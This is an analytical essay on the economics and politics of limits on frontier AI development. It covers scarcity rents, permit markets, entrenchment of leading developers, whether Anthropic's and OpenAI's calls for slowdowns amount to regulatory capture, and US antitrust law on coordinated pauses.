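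Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that frontier training runs have become about 2.4 times as expensive every year since 2016. They argue that developers must put all their revenue into the next model because competitors catch up with any company that stops. Matsuoka (2026) projects in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that a single frontier training run will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, up from about $1.5 billion in 2026. A limit that prevented even part of this increase could be worth more to developers than a modest scarcity rent. A cap on the share of compute used for research would save them less, because they could keep buying as many chips as before and use them to serve customers.

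A leader confident of winning may still be worse off under a limit. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one developer is so far ahead that spending 40 gives it a 90% chance of winning. Its expected profit is 90 − 40 = 50. If a limit cuts its spending to 10 but evens the odds, its expected profit falls to 50 − 10 = 40. If it spends 10 and keeps its 90% chance, its expected profit rises to 90 − 10 = 80. The leader's attitude to a limit should therefore depend heavily on whether the limit would preserve its lead.

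### What limits the rent

A fixed stock of compute earns a rent only while it limits production. Song explains this with a model in which the owners of compute earn a fixed proportion of what producers spend on other inputs, when those inputs can partly replace compute. Suppose the rent equals that spending. If technology becomes twice as productive and demand stays the same, producers can keep using all the compute with a quarter as much of everything else, and the rent also falls to a quarter of its previous level.

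Suppose the state in the worked example caps chips at 50, and better software then lets each chip supply two units of AI services instead of one. The cost per unit falls from 20 to 13, because two units now share the costs of the chip and the data centre. At a price of 13, customers want 87 units, which need fewer than 44 chips, so the cap no longer binds and the rent disappears. If the state had capped AI services at 50 units instead, the price would have stayed at 50 and the rent would have risen from 1,500 to 1,850.

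Matsuoka assumes that the efficiency of running models improves by 30% a year, which would double it in a little over two and a half years. Demand will probably grow in that time too. Matsuoka calculates that the data centres companies have announced can pay for themselves only if use of AI roughly doubles every year for four years. If it does, demand will grow faster than efficiency, and a cap on chips will become tighter over time.

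Foreign and open-weight models limit what developers can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who see cheap open-weight models as a ceiling on frontier prices, report that in spring 2026 the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nishball and colleagues reply that such models are noticeably worse at real work and barely affect what Anthropic can charge.

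For difficult tasks, the price gap supports Nishball and colleagues. A developer can charge at most the price of the open-weight model plus whatever its own model's extra quality is worth to the customer. Someone who pays $25 when a substitute is available for $1.15 must value the extra quality at $23.85 or more. But many tasks don't need that extra quality. Matsuoka considers it plausible that customers will pay premium prices for only 10% to 20% of tokens. He also reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched or beat leading closed models on some coding tests at about a sixth of the price. If a limit let such models catch up, frontier developers would have to lower their prices.

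Evasion also limits the value of a permit, because no company will pay more for one than it costs to operate without it. Suppose a company can supply AI services without a permit at an extra cost of 2 a unit, plus a one in ten chance of a fine of 100 a unit. Evasion then costs 12 a unit on average. Companies will evade the cap until the price falls to 32, where customers buy 68 units, 18 of them illegal. This cuts the value of each of the 50 permits from 30 to 12, and the total rent from 1,500 to 600. Companies that hold permits therefore have a financial reason to support strict inspections of everyone else.

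## Would caps and licences entrench the leading AI companies?

Some caps and licences would protect the leading AI companies from competition, while others would help their competitors catch up. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worry a slowdown could consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others are trying to reach them. A limit entrenches the leaders only if it makes them harder to join or overtake. This is separate from who collects the scarcity rent, because a company can own valuable permits and still lose its customers to a newcomer that buys its own.

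### The cost of complying

Following a rule can cost a small company about as much as it costs a large one. Suppose a licence requires tests, audits and legal work that cost $30 million a year. A frontier developer with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $60 million would spend 50%. If neither lost any customers, the frontier developer could recover the money by raising its prices 0.1%, but the start-up would have to raise its prices 50%. A requirement whose cost grows with sales, such as a fee for each user, doesn't have this effect.

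European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies, though not mainly through compliance costs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, restricts how companies handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on vendors, the outside companies that websites use to place advertisements, measure audiences or host videos. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

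A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, but concentration among vendors had risen by 17% because sites were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. To see how both can happen, suppose one large vendor has 100 customers and several small vendors have 100 between them. If the large vendor loses 5 customers and the small ones lose 25, total use falls by 15%, but the large vendor's share rises from 50% to 56%.

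By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared. Concentration among advertising vendors had at first risen by 25% and was still 6% above its starting level. Small vendors may have adapted to the law, but websites may instead have stopped worrying about penalties, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020. Use of vendors had also been growing for years before the law, which makes the law's longer-term effect hard to measure. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their bigger share to charge more.

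They suggest that websites kept large vendors because those vendors offered better products or lower legal risk. Similarly, a hospital that might face a penalty for using an unsafe AI model could prefer a well-known developer, even if the law exempted small developers from every test.

### Exempting small companies

Governments can spare small companies the cost of compliance by regulating only large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems, and argue that a high threshold would reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

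A threshold also gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year once research spending passes $1 billion, and each extra dollar of research earns a company $1.10. A company that raised its spending from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would gain $10 million from the research and lose $50 million to compliance. Unless it can spend more than $1.5 billion, the point at which it would come out ahead, it does better to stay just below $1 billion. This helps the leaders, because companies of that size are among their most likely challengers.

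This obstacle would probably not hold back a fast-growing company for long. A research budget that doubled every year would grow from $1 billion to $1.5 billion in about seven months.

The cliff is much higher if the threshold triggers a cap on research. Suppose a law limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute but exempts companies with up to 100,000 chips. A company with exactly 100,000 chips could use 64,000 of them for this research (64% is the starting share in Larsen and Dean's illustration). If it bought one more chip, it could use only 15,000. It would need about 427,000 chips in total to get back to 64,000, which would take about two years if it doubled its stock every year.

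A law could remove the cliff by allowing every company 64,000 research chips, plus 15% of any chips beyond its first 100,000. A company that grew from 100,000 chips to 110,000 could then increase its research chips from 64,000 to 65,500. But a leader with a million chips could use 199,000 of them for research instead of 150,000. Lowering the rate from 15% to about 9.6% would bring the leader back to 150,000.

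Any exemption for small companies also gives large ones a reason to split into several small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle this because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They also think the few companies capable of frontier work would find it hard to hide.

### Market power over permits

If companies can trade permits, a company that holds or needs a large share of them can influence their price. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) analyses a market with one dominant company and many small ones that take the price as given. The dominant company leaves the price undistorted only if it receives exactly as many free permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it receives more, it keeps the price too high by selling too few, and if it receives fewer, it keeps the price too low by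 buying too few.

Suppose the state issues 100 permits for AI training. The first permit is worth 100 to a leading developer, the second 99, and so on. A group of small developers values its permits the same way. In a competitive market, each side would end up with 50 permits and the price would be 50, no matter how the state first divided them.

If the leader receives 80 permits and knows that its sales affect the price, it won't sell 30 of them. Each extra permit it sells lowers the price of all the others it is selling, so it stops when

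price − (permits sold × fall in price per extra permit) = value of its last permit.

The leader reaches that point after selling 20 permits, at a price of 60. Selling one more would bring in about 60 but reduce revenue from the others by about 20, for a net gain of about 40, which is what the leader's own last permit is worth to it.

| Free permits for the leader | What the leader does | Price | Permits the leader ends up with | Permits the small developers end up with |
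|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Sells 20 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | Doesn't trade | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | Buys 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The first row is therefore the only case in which the leader's market power leaves small developers with fewer permits than they would have in a competitive market. In the last row, they end up with more, although they receive less for the permits they sell. Grandfathering could lead to the first case if it gave a leader permits for past training runs that it no longer planned to repeat.

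In principle, a government could give each company exactly as many permits as it will use. In *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, a survey of this research, Montero (2009) argues that regulators rarely know enough to do this and that politics would get in the way even if they did. Large shares are also common. For example, four companies received 43% of the American sulphur permits for 1995 to 1999.

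### Hoarding permits

A company might also buy permits it doesn't need, in order to raise its competitors' costs. Montero credits this idea to Misiolek and Elder (1989), who extended Hahn's model to companies that also compete for customers.

Suppose demand for AI services is again P = 100 − Q and the state issues 50 permits. Small developers spend 20 and need one permit for each unit. A leader with better algorithms also spends 20 per unit but needs only half a permit, and its data centres can supply 40 units. If it buys the 20 permits it needs, the small developers can use the other 30. Customers then buy 70 units at a price of 30. A permit costs 10, which is the price of a unit minus the small developers' other costs of 20. The leader earns 400 before paying for permits and 200 afterwards.

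Now suppose the leader buys 25 permits and leaves 5 unused. The small developers can supply only 25 units, so the price of AI services rises to 35 and a permit costs 15. The leader earns 600 before paying 375 for its permits, so its profit rises to 225. The small developers lose a sixth of their sales.

The leader can profit from buying permits and leaving them unused because it needs fewer permits per unit than its competitors do. If it also needed one permit per unit, the higher permit price would cancel its gain on every unit it sold, and it would lose what it spent on the unused permits.

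Forcing companies to offer unused permits for resale would protect the small developers but not the customers. The leader could make the same profit of 225 by selling 30 units instead of 40 and buying only the 15 permits it needed. AI services would still cost 35, but the small developers would supply 35 units instead of 25.

Montero doubts that a desire to raise competitors' costs changes permit trading much. In one example from Montero's survey, a large company uses its market power over customers, and the prices of permits and of its product both rise, but it trades no more permits than before. Because it has cut output to keep prices high, it needs fewer permits, which offsets its reason to keep them from others. Montero found little evidence from real markets, but cites one study arguing that Californian electricity companies used the regional market for nitrogen oxide permits to strengthen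 their power over electricity prices.

Letting companies save permits for later years makes a dominant seller stronger and a dominant buyer weaker. A large buyer can try to keep the price down by buying slowly, but other companies know it will need more permits later, so they hold on to theirs. In an example from Montero, there is a stock of saved permits and the cap later tightens. When the large company received the whole stock, it raised the initial price by 55%. When it received none, it lowered the price by only about 4%. A government worried about entrenchment should therefore be most careful about giving leading companies large numbers of free permits that never expire.

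These dangers apply only to tradable permits. Most proposed limits on AI, including caps on each company's research share, would give a leading company none to hoard.

### Chips that companies already own

A limit on new AI chips favours companies that already own chips. Matsuoka compares the cost of running AI models on new hardware with the cost of running them on older chips whose purchase cost has already been recovered. He measures the cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved from a chip's memory, because moving data is the main limit on how fast a model can produce text. A company that bought new chips in 2026 would have a full cost of about $0.174 per petabyte, 3.2 times the roughly $0.054 an established company would spend to run its old ones.

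At any price between those two figures, the established company covers its running costs and the newcomer loses money. At $0.10, for example, the established company makes $0.046 on each petabyte after running costs, while the newcomer loses $0.074.

These figures come from a scenario model with no cap, and the gap reflects expensive memory. The model projects that the gap will narrow to 1.9 times in 2027, then widen to about three times by the end of the decade, or more than four if the memory shortage lasts. The comparison covers only running AI models, not training them.

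A cap could widen the gap. On Matsuoka's assumptions, hardware accounts for about $0.149 of the newcomer's $0.174 cost. If a cap made new hardware 50% more expensive, the newcomer's cost would rise to about $0.249, or 4.6 times the established company's running cost.

The ratio exaggerates the advantage in one respect, because running costs leave out what an old chip could earn elsewhere. Its owner could rent it to another company, just as a company given a free permit could sell the permit. When chips are scarce, rents are high, and an owner gives up that income if it uses its chips to sell AI services cheaply and keep a newcomer out.

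The owner of the chips also isn't necessarily a leading AI developer. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic rents an entire data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips from Elon Musk's xAI and SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, and that most of the world's compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. So a cap on new chips would help Google more clearly than it would help a developer that rents.

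Older chips hold less memory, so it takes more of them to run a very large model. One copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 needs about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips but only three of the newer GB300s. A newcomer with new chips may therefore compete better in serving such models. A government could reduce the established companies' advantage by limiting the total computing power each company uses, including power from chips it bought before the law.

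### Decisions behind closed doors

Officials can favour the leading AI companies without writing a rule that favours them. The use of secret criteria and hand-picked partners under Executive Order 14409 helps companies that have regular contact with the government. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, counted the White House's plan to vet models before wide release among several arrangements that could slow frontier AI development without a formal agreement.

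Uncertainty about how long a review will take also does more harm to a company with little cash. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month, has $50 million left and can't earn anything until officials approve its model. It can survive a review of up to five months. If investors don't know whether the review will take one month or eight, they may refuse to fund the start-up. A large developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

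The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that when dominant companies can shape regulation, weak transparency, conflicts of interest and lobbying can distort competition. It also notes that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. These warnings concern AI markets in general and are not findings about a particular licence.

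Government discretion can also hurt a leading company, as it did when export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market. Good relations with the government may therefore matter more than size.

### When followers catch up

A limit that applies only to the most advanced developers could weaken them. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and a new rule halves the leader's speed but not the follower's. After a year the leader has made six months of progress and the follower twelve, so they are level. If the rule then applies to the follower as well, neither can easily pull ahead. Customers can choose between two equally good models, so both companies have to lower their prices.

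Siegler compares the frontier in August 2026 to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The comparison fits this kind of limit because the leader keeps first place but loses its gap to the cars behind.

Followers can also copy, which takes fewer resources than inventing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

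A follower can go further by training its model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1, and 59% on a harder science test, against 72%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so distillation alone would probably not have closed that gap.

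Copying helps a follower less as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. It also depends on access to the leader's models. A research cap or Amodei's waiting period would let a leader keep selling its newest model, so followers could continue to learn from its answers. A rule that delayed release or allowed only trusted partners to use the model would deprive followers of those answers, even if its only purpose was safety.

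A developer that caught up with the leader's models would still have fewer chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead of a few months in research is worth little if China can copy or steal the models, but that the United States would keep about nine times as much compute as China during a slowdown. Parrack suggests that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast. By the same reasoning, the larger of two companies in one country could pull ahead again once a temporary limit ended.

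### Would a cap add much to existing barriers?

A cap might make little difference if few companies could afford to enter anyway. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, warned that the cost of compute and data could leave the market for the most advanced models extremely concentrated. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj similarly expected newcomers to copy the technology successfully but struggle to get computing power and private data, which the large companies control.

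The market has since become more open than these forecasts implied. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over three years, the number offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months. Some of those eight sell cheap models, so they aren't all competing to build the most capable one. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

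A limit could therefore reduce competition, but mostly below the frontier. Compliance costs of $50 million would add only about 3% to the $1.5 billion that Matsuoka estimates for a frontier training run, so they are unlikely to discourage anyone who can raise the rest. Matsuoka also expects the cost of matching an earlier generation of frontier models to fall to around $5 million by 2030. Compliance costs of $50 million would be ten times the training budget of a company doing that. Exempting small companies from these costs would therefore help those followers a lot, but it would do almost nothing for a new frontier developer.

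### Which designs protect the leaders?

| Design | Likely effect on competition | What would reduce the leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same tests and audits for every developer | Discourages small companies | A size threshold |
| Research cap above a size threshold | Lets small companies grow, but stops them at the threshold | A basic allowance for every company |
| Free tradable permits based on past use | Can let a dominant company withhold permits | Smaller free allocations, with expiry dates and resale of unused permits |
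| Limit on new chips only | Favours owners of existing chips | Counting existing chips too |
| Approval under secret criteria | Favours companies with government ties | Published criteria and deadlines |
| Delay before release | Protects models already on sale and slows copying | Applying it only to the most capable models |
| Research limit on frontier developers only | Lets followers catch up | Already favours followers |

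One law could combine limits that work against each other. Suppose a government slows research at the frontier but also restricts new chips for everyone. Companies behind the frontier could do as much research as they liked, but they might not be able to get the chips. The leaders would improve more slowly but keep their lead.

Research-share caps are harder to classify. Larger companies can still do more research, because each company's allowance grows with the number of chips it has. Under a 15% cap, a start-up that has no customers yet must find other work for 85% of its chips, while an established developer can use that share to serve its existing customers. If the law counted renting out chips as serving customers, the start-up could rent its spare chips to other companies, but its research funding would then depend on rental prices.

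## Are AI companies' calls for limits an attempt at capture?

Only some of what AI companies have asked for would help a company earn scarcity rents. Anthropic, which has campaigned for limits more than any other leading developer, wants permission to coordinate with its rivals and supports tight controls on chip sales to China, both of which could raise its profits. But it also wants to exempt smaller competitors from limits and to stay liable for harm it causes. Other parts of the industry have spent heavily to prevent strict regulation.

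### Motive, effect and public interest

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually claim that the companies want limits because they expect to profit, that the limits would in fact increase their profits, and that the limits would be bad for the public. Each of these claims can be true without the others. DuPont supported a ban on CFCs in large part because it expected to sell the replacements, and the ban still protected the ozone layer.

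A company's internal documents would be the best evidence of its motives. Without them, outsiders can check whether the company also supports rules that would cost it money, and whether its position changes when its interests change. Whatever the companies intended, a limit's effect on profits depends on how the government writes the rule.

A limit harms the public if its costs exceed its benefits. The cap in the first worked example is worth having if the lower risk is worth more than the 450 in lost trade plus whatever the companies waste on lobbying for permits, which could be more than 900. Capture can therefore make a worthwhile limit harmful, but a company's profit from a limit does not by itself show that the limit is harmful.

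### What a rent-seeking company would want

A company seeking rents would ask for free rights based on its past activity, barriers to new and foreign competitors, and permission to coordinate with its existing rivals. It would resist auctions and taxes, which would transfer the rent to the state. It would also resist liability, or offer to accept regulation in exchange for immunity from lawsuits.

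An AI company might also ask the government to require something the company already does. Suppose a safety measure costs each developer $20 million a year and only one developer has adopted it. A law requiring the measure would add nothing to that developer's costs and $20 million a year to each rival's. But a company that sincerely wanted the measure, and feared that less careful rivals would undercut it, would ask for the same law.

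### OpenAI's changing position

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. He also asked senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was clearly ahead, so many people suspected that it wanted licensing in order to protect its lead.

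OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't fit the capture theory well. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released their models would be disastrous. By then OpenAI had several close competitors, so a licence that kept others out would have been more useful to it than in 2023. Washington had also become much less friendly to regulation, which may explain the change better than OpenAI's market position does.

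OpenAI has since moved back towards federal rules. In June 2026 it published a plan that would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, as described in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic's requests

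Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls for mandatory testing and compares AI models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. Approved outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

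The request that looks most like rent-seeking came in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competition law might forbid this, so Amodei asked the US government to mediate the talks or permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

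The November sequel, which proposed the waiting period, also asked for policies that a rent-seeking company should oppose. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

| Policy | What a rent-seeking company would want | Anthropic's position |
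|---|---|---|
| Rules for smaller competitors | The same fixed costs for everyone | Exemptions, or lighter tests behind the frontier |
| Chip sales to China | Tight limits | Tight limits |
| Cooperation between rivals | Permission to coordinate | A narrow antitrust waiver |
| Liability for harm | Immunity for companies that obey the rules | No immunity |
| Taxes on AI companies | None | Possible taxes to fund income support, if AI causes lasting job losses |

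The strongest evidence against a simple capture story is that Anthropic did not ask for immunity from liability, though immunity would be valuable to a large company and Anthropic could easily have requested it as part of a deal. Support for a tax is weaker evidence, since Amodei mentions it as one option for circumstances that may not arise. Auctions have hardly come up, because a test or a waiting period creates no permits to sell.

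Anthropic's support for state laws is harder to interpret. Fifty different laws would add to the fixed costs that weigh most on start-ups, so critics can see that support as another way to burden competitors. But stricter state laws would also bind Anthropic.

Chip controls fit the capture story best. As the earlier examples showed, a cheap foreign rival can wipe out the value of a permit, so an American developer that expected a limit at home would have good reason to hold back Chinese developers too. Amodei gives a different reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both motives lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy which one matters more.

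Anthropic has also not always wanted stricter rules. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove a proposed agency from SB 1047 and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes this as waffling. These positions are poor evidence that Anthropic wanted a burdensome law to drive out its rivals, but they suggest that the company weighed the burden on itself.

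### Do voluntary sacrifices prove sincerity?

Anthropic has accepted some limits before any law required them. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company said on 30 November it had put off training its next model until at least January. Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period.

A purely self-interested company might do the same. If a delay costs a developer $300 million but raises the chance of a law worth $5 billion to it by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is $500 million, which is more than the delay costs. A sacrifice is convincing evidence of good motives only if it costs more than the company could expect to recover through politics, and nobody outside Anthropic knows either figure.

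*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the delay was announced. As an event study of capture, this proves very little, because it covers a few hours of trading in one company, eleven days after it joined the stock market. The cotton dust research showed that even a much longer series of share prices can easily mislead. Shareholders may have expected limits to raise profits, or they may simply have expected worse news.

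### Where the industry's money went

If AI companies generally expected to profit from limits, we would expect them to spend money to get them. Early in the 2026 election campaign, much more money went to groups opposing limits than to groups supporting them. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws and prefers one light national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups, which support state candidates friendly to the industry. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

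Spending on federal lobbying was smaller. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million and Meta spent more than $26 million, though these totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on subjects unrelated to AI safety.

These sums are evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict limits, but they don't show what any one company wants, because companies' interests differ. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which would suffer from high compliance costs. A developer close to the frontier might gain from a rule that slowed only the leader.

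Individual positions also changed during the year. Brockman, who had helped fund the campaign against strict state laws, joined Altman in November in proposing two safety principles for the entire industry. They did so only hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026). The article quotes an online commenter who accused Anthropic of wanting a bank-style federal charter and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before its money ran out. The commenter offers no evidence, but does point out that a leader and a struggling rival could support the same limit for different reasons.

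### The accusation and the replies

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that only it could easily satisfy. The argument resumed in August 2026, after another investor, Gavin Baker, said trusted sources had told him of a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks responded that Amodei himself had never directly denied it (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Neither an unnamed source's memory of a conversation nor a company's denial is strong evidence of motive.

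Sacks also warned that a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave models queuing for approval and handicap the United States against China. This argument about the public interest fits poorly with the accusation of capture, because a queue would delay Anthropic's models too and benefit Chinese competitors. Anthropic could profit from the queue only if it got through faster than others or already had the best model on sale.

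Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent tests, that a start-up with ten employees could not cope with a complex set of rules, and that restrictions on open-source models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic.

Amodei responded to the first two points in a post that August. He wrote that equating regulation with capture is too simple, because the effect depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and cited SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million. That slightly overstates the exemption. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but a smaller company that trains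 a very large model must still publish some information and report serious incidents.

Amodei has the better argument on this point. Ten people cannot train a model above the compute threshold without an enormous budget, and a company with that much money can probably afford the tests. But the exemptions may not last, because a legislature can start with Anthropic's proposal and lower the threshold later.

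Miller's point about open models is stronger. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Almost any open model would therefore fail a test of whether users could remove its safeguards, even if its developer were large and careful. Amodei says the rules should leave room for open-weight models, and supports testing them only as they approach the frontier. But a model close to the frontier is the kind that could force Anthropic to lower its prices, so the same rule might both prevent real harm and earn Anthropic a rent.

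Amodei also argued in August that slowing only the best models would hurt the frontier companies commercially and help their challengers. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements seem to conflict, but they may be about different competitors. If all the frontier companies slow down together, they keep their positions relative to each other but lose ground to the companies behind them.

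Even so, the leaders could profit from a limit that exempts followers. It could save them money on research, as in the earlier example of two developers racing for a prize, and those savings could exceed what they lose by giving up part of their lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting AI companies police themselves. Karpf points out that when Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A sincere company can still misjudge a rule that benefits it, so the objection holds even for people who think well of the company's leaders.

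Kahn argues, by contrast, that rules can serve the public interest even if they favor large companies. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and few people would want to abolish those rules, although large chains probably find them easier to follow. The comparison works for ordinary safety standards, which any restaurant can meet, but less well for a quota, which would be like allowing only 50 restaurants in the city.

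### What researchers have found

Most research on capture in AI policy explains how capture could happen, and little measures whether it has. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), the industry's social prestige (7) and its influence on the media (7).

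The experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that neglected some goals in favour of others. This is almost the reverse of what Sacks fears, and it fits better with where the campaign money went. But 17 interviews can only show what a small group of specialists believed. The number who mentioned a channel doesn't measure how powerful it is, and the researchers did not trace any particular law to a company's influence. They also finished their work before the frontier companies began asking for a slowdown.

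*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), in the journal AI & Society, is closer to Sacks's view. It argues that AI safety rules create enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and that earlier research has paid too little attention to this. It also reviews several proposals for reducing the danger. The argument is philosophical and political and isn't tested on data, so it gives a reason to examine each rule closely but doesn't show how often capture occurs.

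In an article, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, suggests why AI companies might want capture now. It applies Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, with safety campaigners as the Baptists. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, with about ten more close behind, and that the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. This competition gives companies a strong reason to seek protection. The institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that the alliance between them and the companies need not be cynical.

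In AI, the two roles can also overlap. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow frontier AI development. Many of them probably own shares in their employers and fear what those employers are building.

A motive to seek capture is not evidence that a company is attempting it. The R Street Institute's remedy, which would rely more on private rules such as industry standards and insurers' conditions, has its own risk of capture because established companies often write private standards too. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, had six members in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

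### When is it legal to slow down together?

Companies that agree with each other to slow down look much like a cartel under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what is called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification.

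*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that a formal agreement to stop developing models risks being treated as illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids might lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would want to avoid the years of litigation needed to test this.

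The features that make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. Companies will stop only if each can check that the others have stopped and can respond if they haven't. Cartels need the same checks and penalties to keep their members from cheating, and both are good evidence of an agreement.

| What the companies do | Position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each decides on its own to slow down | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
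| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Easier to defend, but still risky |
| They agree with one another to pause | Possibly illegal whatever the reason |
| They jointly lobby for a law that slows everyone down | Generally protected |
| They obey a law that slows everyone down | No conspiracy, because the law requires it |

The protection for lobbying comes largely from a 1961 case in which railways campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to lobby the government together, even if they hope to damage their competitors. So it would generally be legal for Anthropic and OpenAI to campaign for a cap purely to get rich.

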